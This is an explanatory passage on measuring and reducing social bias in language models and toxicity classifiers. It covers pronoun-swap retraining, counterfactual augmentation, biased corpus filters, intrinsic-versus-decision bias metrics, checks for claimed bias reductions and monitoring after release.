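Training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, but they can repeat part of the training if its developers have published intermediate versions and the exact order of the data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of models for this kind of experiment, with 154 saved versions of each.

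Researchers took four language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, went back to a version of each saved shortly before the end of training, and trained it again on the remaining 7% of the data with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For one model, they also tried changing the last 21%. Everything else, including the order of the texts, was identical to the original run, so any systematic difference must come from the pronouns.

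In every model, the change reduced the preference for stereotyped answers on WinoBias and had little effect on general language ability. The largest model began to favour answers that contradict the stereotype. This shows that a late change to a small part of the corpus can outweigh what the model learned earlier. It also shows that swapping in only one direction risks replacing one bias with another, which was presumably not the aim.

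Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more targeted change to OLMo 2, an open language model, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Test an early version of the model on WinoBias and select the sentence pairs that it gets right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one.
2. Take the batch of training data that the model processed just before that version, and find the documents in it that mention the occupations in those sentences.
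3. In those documents, change every pronoun of the stereotyped gender to the other gender, even if it refers to somebody else.
4. Go back to the version saved before that batch, train it separately on the altered batch and on the original one, and compare the results.

The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both male and female stereotypes. It shrank more in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with. The intervention was quite small, altering between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents in a batch but less than 1% of the tokens.

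The tests were also small, with between 18 and 91 sentence pairs depending on the model and the direction of the stereotype. The experiment covers only a short stretch early in training, and some of the effect might disappear by the end. Identical training runs gave slightly different results because of random variation in the hardware, so Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three times.

Both experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between a corpus and a model. They also include a comparison with a model trained on the same text without the swaps, which makes Görge and colleagues' results on swapped text less encouraging.

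But these two studies measured only the language model, not a classifier built from it. If a developer fine-tunes the altered model on biased labelled examples, Steed and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit will be lost. The benefit is more likely to last in a prompted classifier, because the language model itself makes the decision. Even then, weakening the link between "nurse" and "she" may not stop the classifier from wrongly flagging harmless comments about Muslims, so a developer would have to test for that separately.

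### Keeping the model's command of language

An alternative that takes less computation is to continue pretraining a finished model on text with swapped identity terms. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) did this with BERT and similar models in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. On their own measure, which compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, BERT's bias fell from 1.27 to 0.08. Like the pronoun experiments, this measures the model's word predictions, not how a classifier treats people.

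Continued training on crude swaps can damage a model's language ability, because the altered sentences differ from natural text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Context-CDA to avoid this. A program first swaps the gendered words in each sentence. A larger language model, Llama 3 8B, then rephrases the sentence and adds context to make it read more like natural text.

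The last step removes the 30% of sentences whose meaning the smaller model is most uncertain about. To calculate this uncertainty, the program samples several versions of each sentence and groups those that mean the same thing.

The table compares plain swaps with Context-CDA. The language score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one.

| Model | Additional training | StereoSet (best: 50) | CrowS-Pairs (best: 50) | Language score |
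|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

Plain swaps lowered BERT's language ability by 11.5 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by only 1.2. Context-CDA's advantage in reducing bias was much smaller, and GPT-2 did slightly better on CrowS-Pairs with plain swaps. BERT's StereoSet score remained well above 50.

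Parihar and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on specific tasks, including predicting occupations from biographies. Context-CDA reduced gender bias about as much as plain swaps, and was clearly better on only one of the three tasks for BERT and on none for GPT-2. So the main reason to use it is to protect the model's language ability, which matters most if the same model is used for many purposes.

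### Filters that remove minority groups' text

Curating a general corpus can also create bias, because many of the filters that remove toxic or low-quality text before pretraining are themselves biased text classifiers. Simpler filters remove any page that contains a word from a blocklist, whatever the context.

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a widely used pretraining corpus made from filtered web pages, and found that its blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Haq and Saldías cite a 2025 study in which Deas and colleagues found that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English. The dialect made up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets. These shares don't show how much the filters removed, since that also depends on how common the dialect was before filtering.

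A toxicity classifier's error rates indicate the possible loss. The network that Sap and colleagues trained on the Founta tweets wrongly classified 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, but 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Suppose a filter with these error rates processes a million harmless documents, of which 5,000 are in African American English. It keeps 3,700 of those and about 950,000 of the rest, so the dialect's share falls from 0.50% to 0.39%.

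Large corpora often go through several filters. If three filters had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, only about 2,000 of the 5,000 documents would remain, and the share would be 0.23%. Real filters probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make the loss smaller.

Removing the filters wouldn't necessarily make a model fairer. If 580 of 1,000 documents containing "gay" are abusive, a filter that removes 90% of the abusive documents and half of the harmless ones leaves 58 abusive and 210 harmless. The abusive share falls from 58% to 22%, so the word becomes a weaker sign of abuse. But the training data also contains half as many harmless uses of the word, which could make the model worse at understanding harmless text about gay people. Whether the filter is worth using depends on its error rates, which developers can measure.

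A developer can compare a filter's error rates across groups and dialects on a labelled sample before running it on the whole corpus. Reading some of the removed documents also helps, since searching them for identity terms won't find text in a minority dialect. If the filter removes far more harmless text for one group than for others, the developer can raise the threshold, retrain the filter or restore the documents it wrongly removed.

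A biased filter can also affect later filters. If a developer builds the next toxicity classifier on a language model trained on little African American English, that classifier will probably misclassify text in that dialect too. Using it to filter the next corpus would remove more of that text.

### Where to spend the effort

A developer who controls the pretraining data should check the filters first, because checking them takes few resources compared with training a model and a filtering mistake affects everyone who uses the model. Swapping pronouns or other identity terms late in training is worth trying for specific stereotypes, provided the swaps go in both directions and the developer compares the result with ordinary training. Swapping shouldn't replace work on the task data, because fine-tuning may undo much of its effect.

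Steed and colleagues' regression and Qian and colleagues' comparison both suggest that the labelled examples are the best place to start when fine-tuning an existing model. Because a pretrained model may already associate a group with abuse, the task data need to include correctly labelled, harmless examples about that group. Deleting examples until the word counts look balanced isn't enough. If a gap persists after the task data have improved, it makes sense to choose a different pretrained model or debias the current one.

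A developer who controls only the prompt has the fewest options. Rewording the instructions may reduce a bias, but no wording has worked reliably across models and groups. The developer will probably gain more by comparing several models on a few hundred labelled texts from the actual task, choosing the one with the smallest error gaps between groups, and sending uncertain cases to a person. If no model is good enough, those texts can start a training set for a fine-tuned classifier, as long as the developer keeps a separate set for testing.

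## Judging a claim that bias has been reduced

A lower bias score after a repair doesn't prove that a classifier treats groups more equally. The score may measure the wrong thing, or the improvement may have another cause. Readers of a paper and owners of a classifier can both use these six checks.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the measure concern the classifier's decisions? | Word associations changed but decisions didn't |
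| Can a new classifier still recover the bias? | The repair only hid the bias from one measure |
| Did a control get the same extra data or training? | Ordinary training caused the improvement |
| Does the test use new terms, templates and sources? | The repair works only on the examples used to build it |
| Do several training runs and a second measure agree? | The improvement is luck or a quirk of one test |
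| What happened to each group's error rates? | The gap closed because the favoured group got worse |

### Decisions and internal associations

Tests such as WEAT measure only associations inside a model, like how close "nurse" is to "she". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these associations predict the bias of systems built on the model.

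They trained word embeddings and made many versions with different amounts of bias, either by deleting sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. They then built systems on each version, some to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets and others to work out whom an English pronoun refers to. For each system, they compared its embeddings' WEAT score with the gaps between groups in precision (the share of flagged texts that really are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the system catches).

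WEAT scores correlated moderately with bias in the pronoun task, but only for one of the two types of embedding. For hate speech, there was no reliable relationship in either language. In English, a higher WEAT score went with a larger recall gap when the vectors had been moved, and with a smaller gap when the training text had been changed.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of measure had covered different biases. For example, one WEAT list concerns mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test concerns occupations. When they took the WEAT words from the test data instead, the correlation for the pronoun task was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. But for hate speech it stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. They suspect this is because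 a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful. So their objection is right about the pronoun task, but their results don't support using WEAT to test hate-speech classifiers for bias.

Results for pretrained language models are also mixed. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation disappeared when the internal measure came from a different dataset than the measure of decisions. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared only five models and found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with gender bias in classifying occupations, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. A literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that an internal score can change while a system's behaviour stays the same. A reader should therefore ask for error rates on the actual task.

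### Removed or hidden bias

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods of removing gender from word embeddings. Both methods define a word's bias by its position along the line between "she" and "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. The first method sets this bias to zero for words such as "nurse" whose definitions don't specify a gender. The second trains new vectors that concentrate information about gender in one number, which the developer then removes.

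Gonen and Goldberg used a program to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters by similarity. They also trained a classifier to guess the original bias of other words from their vectors. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Embeddings | Clusters match gender, before → after | Classifier guesses gender, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First method | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.3% → 88.9% |
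| Second method | 100% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

The vector for "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", even though it is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". A hiring classifier trained on biased past decisions could penalise all of these words together. Gonen and Goldberg didn't build such a classifier, and the figures in the table cover only the most strongly gendered words.

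In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), from the University of Antwerp and other universities, took that next step with pretrained models. They tested three debiasing methods on BERT and on ALBERT, a more compact version. The first was pretraining on gender-swapped text. The second, Context-debias, retrains the model until the vectors for words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those for gender words. The third, SentDebias, subtracts the gender direction from the model's output vectors.

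Two methods for debiasing BERT ranked in opposite order on two internal measures of bias. On a version of WEAT, Context-debias cut BERT's effect size from 1.68 to 0.26, while SentDebias left it unchanged. On a measure of how strongly the model expects "he" or "she", Context-debias raised the bias from 1.30 to 1.65, while SentDebias cut it to 0.51. A researcher who reported only one measure could make either method look like a success or a failure.

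Tokpo and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell the vectors of male words from those of female words, and applied it to stereotyped words such as "engineer" and "nurse". Its predictions matched the stereotype 78% of the time for the original BERT and 76% after SentDebias. But its scores were on average only 2 percentage points away from a neutral 50% after SentDebias, down from 20. SentDebias had made the gender signal much weaker but almost as easy to detect, and fine-tuning can amplify a weak signal.

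After Context-debias, the figure was 62%. This may be close to guessing, because the list has more male stereotypes than female ones, and always answering "male" would be right about 59% of the time if every word counts equally.

Finally, they fine-tuned each model to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxicity in Civil Comments. They used ten splits of the data, and trained both with the original task data and with gender-swapped copies added. The table gives BERT's gap between men and women, in percentage points, in recognition rates for occupations and false positive rates for comments.

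| Version of BERT | Occupations, original data | Occupations, with swaps | Comments, original data | Comments, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.5 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| Context-debias | 14.0 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Gender-swapped pretraining | 13.2 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| SentDebias | 13.2 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 4.5 |

Repairing only the pretrained model changed each gap by at most one point. Swapping genders in the task data cut the gap for comments by almost half, and swapping them in the pretraining data as well cut it by two thirds in total. For occupations, the swaps narrowed the gap by only one or two points, no more than the published margins of error. The evidence that task data matter more is therefore much stronger for comments than for occupations.

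### A control with the same training

Adding data or training for longer can change a bias score even if the new data do nothing about bias, so Dixon and colleagues trained a control model with random Wikipedia passages. But Görge and colleagues looked at six earlier studies that debiased models by fine-tuning and found that only two had included a model fine-tuned on unaltered text.

Their results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, show how misleading it can be to compare a debiased model only with the untouched one. On RedditBias, where 0 is best, the untouched model scored −1.24 and the model fine-tuned on context-aware gender swaps scored −1.08. Comparing only these two scores suggests that the swaps helped. But the same model fine-tuned on the original text scored −0.80, so the swaps seem to have left the model more biased than ordinary fine-tuning would have.

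A control can also show that a method didn't cause a drop in performance. Llama 3.1 8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 60.0% to 54.6% after training on the swaps. It fell to 53.6% after training on the original text, so the swaps didn't cause the loss.

For augmentation, the control should get as many extra examples as the repaired classifier, with a similar mix of lengths and labels.

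### New terms, templates and sources

A fix can eliminate the measured bias for the terms a developer chose without reducing it for other terms. Garg and colleagues masked 35 identity terms, which brought the fairness gap for those terms to zero, but "Christian" wasn't among them. After masking, "Some people are Muslim" scored 0.61 for toxicity and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16, a difference of 0.45, compared with 0.42 before masking.

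With the penalty applied only to harmless comments, the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.012 on the training terms but went from 0.091 to 0.095 on the held-out terms. Researchers who tested only the training terms would have reported a 91% reduction in bias.

In the toxicity test that Seshadri and colleagues examined, about 95% of the sentences came from one template, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]", so the overall result mostly reflects that kind of sentence. Rewording raised the false negative equality difference from 1.96 to 6.41 for the template with the fewest sentences, but this increase barely affected the overall result. A developer who used templates for training should also test on templates with different grammar and report the results for each one.

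When testing on real text, holding out a whole website or dataset is better than holding out a random sample, which has the same skews as the training data. Perspective, for example, did much worse on other datasets than on Civil Comments.

### Several runs and a second measure

Training starts from random values and takes examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different classifiers. Seshadri and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that repeated training runs and found that the gaps between groups varied substantially, even though overall accuracy is often stable.

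In the Antwerp study, the false positive gap for the unchanged BERT was 11.8 points, with a margin of 4. If that margin is a standard deviation and the gaps follow a bell curve, a second run of the same model would show a gap at least 5 points smaller about one time in five. A researcher who trained each version once could easily publish that difference as a reduction in bias. If the gaps were averaged over ten independent runs of each version, a drop that large would occur by chance in about one in 400 comparisons.

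Two tests with the same purpose can also disagree. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, scored ordinary and debiased language models for gender stereotypes on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The correlation between the two tests' rankings of the models was only 0.33, which was not statistically significant. StereoSet has more sentences about personality, and CrowS-Pairs has more about behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.67 after they corrected faulty sentences and balanced the types of stereotype.

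Both benchmarks measure internal associations, however, so agreement between them would still be weak evidence about a classifier. A substitution test and a comparison of error rates on real text are more useful together. In the Antwerp study, swapping gender in a biography changed the original BERT classifier's score by 5.1 points on average, and SentDebias cut this to 0.7. But the gap in recognition between men and women only fell from 13.5 to 13.2 points.

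### Error rates for each group

Suppose a developer changes a toxicity classifier to reduce its bias, and tests it on 1,000 harmless and 100 toxic comments about Muslims and the same number of each about Christians. The developer reports that the gap between the false positive rates for the two groups has fallen from 12 percentage points to 2.

| Comments about | Harmless comments flagged, before | Harmless comments flagged, after | Toxic comments missed, before | Toxic comments missed, after |
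|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 4% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Muslims | 16% | 17% | 10% | 14% |
| Gap (points) | 12 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither group is better off. The classifier now flags 320 harmless comments instead of 200 and misses 34 toxic ones instead of 30. People who write about Muslims lose slightly more harmless comments than before, and Muslims get less protection from abuse.

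The claim could pass the other five checks, since it concerns decisions on real comments and the result could hold up against a control, on new data and over many runs. The problem is visible only in the separate rates. If the false positive rates had become 6% for Christians and 8% for Muslims, the gap would also be 2 points, but the classifier would flag 140 harmless comments instead of 200.

In one of the Antwerp experiments, the researchers started from the Context-debias version of BERT and deleted gender words and names from the training comments. The false positive gap fell from 12.8 to 3.2 points, the smallest for any version of BERT in the study. But accuracy fell from 89.5% to 70.1% on comments about women, and from 93.1% to 87.4% on comments about men. *How Far Can It Go?* reports a margin of 22 points on the 70.1% figure, so training probably failed in some of the ten runs. A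 classifier that puts nearly every comment in the same category has almost no false positive gap. Park and colleagues' repaired classifier, which made frequent errors about both men and women, is a milder case of the same problem.

Moving the threshold can also change these rates, so for a fair comparison the developer should set each version's threshold so that both miss the same overall share of abuse. The developer can then see how many harmless comments each version flags for each group. Small groups need their own margins of error, and if a group's results are too uncertain to judge, the developer should say so.

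### Monitoring after release

A classifier that passes every check can still become biased in use. People invent new insults and spellings, and a harmless word can become a slur. A war or an election can suddenly make a group a target. If the share of comments mentioning a nationality that are toxic rises from 10% to 40%, a classifier retrained on recent comments may learn to treat mentions of that nationality as a sign of abuse.

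Görge and colleagues recommend that developers keep reducing bias each time they fine-tune or deploy a model. For a classifier, this could mean running two tests every month. The first uses a fixed set of labelled texts, so the results should change only if the model or its settings do. The second uses a fresh random sample of real posts that people label without seeing the classifier's score. If error rates rise only on the fresh sample, the language or topics have probably changed. If they rise on the fixed set too, someone has probably changed the model, which can happen without notice when a site buys the service from another company.

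The fresh sample has to be fairly large. To measure a false positive rate of about 10% to within 3 points, a developer needs about 384 harmless posts about each group. Missed abuse is harder to measure because most posts that pass the filter are harmless. In the invented forum from the first section, only 20 of the 875 comments that passed were toxic, so people would have to read about 4,400 such comments to find 100 toxic ones.

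People can save work by reading a larger share of the comments that score just below the threshold than of those that score lower. If they read every comment just below the threshold but only one in ten of the rest, each comment they read from the rest should count ten times in the error rate. They still need to read some low-scoring comments, because a comment containing a slur that the classifier has never seen may score close to zero.

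User complaints help find new problems, but they don't give error rates. People can appeal when a site deletes their post, but nobody appeals when the classifier misses abuse. Some groups may also complain less often because they don't expect an answer. Moderators who know the affected communities can suggest new terms for the test set, and the developer should keep some of those terms out of the next round of training.
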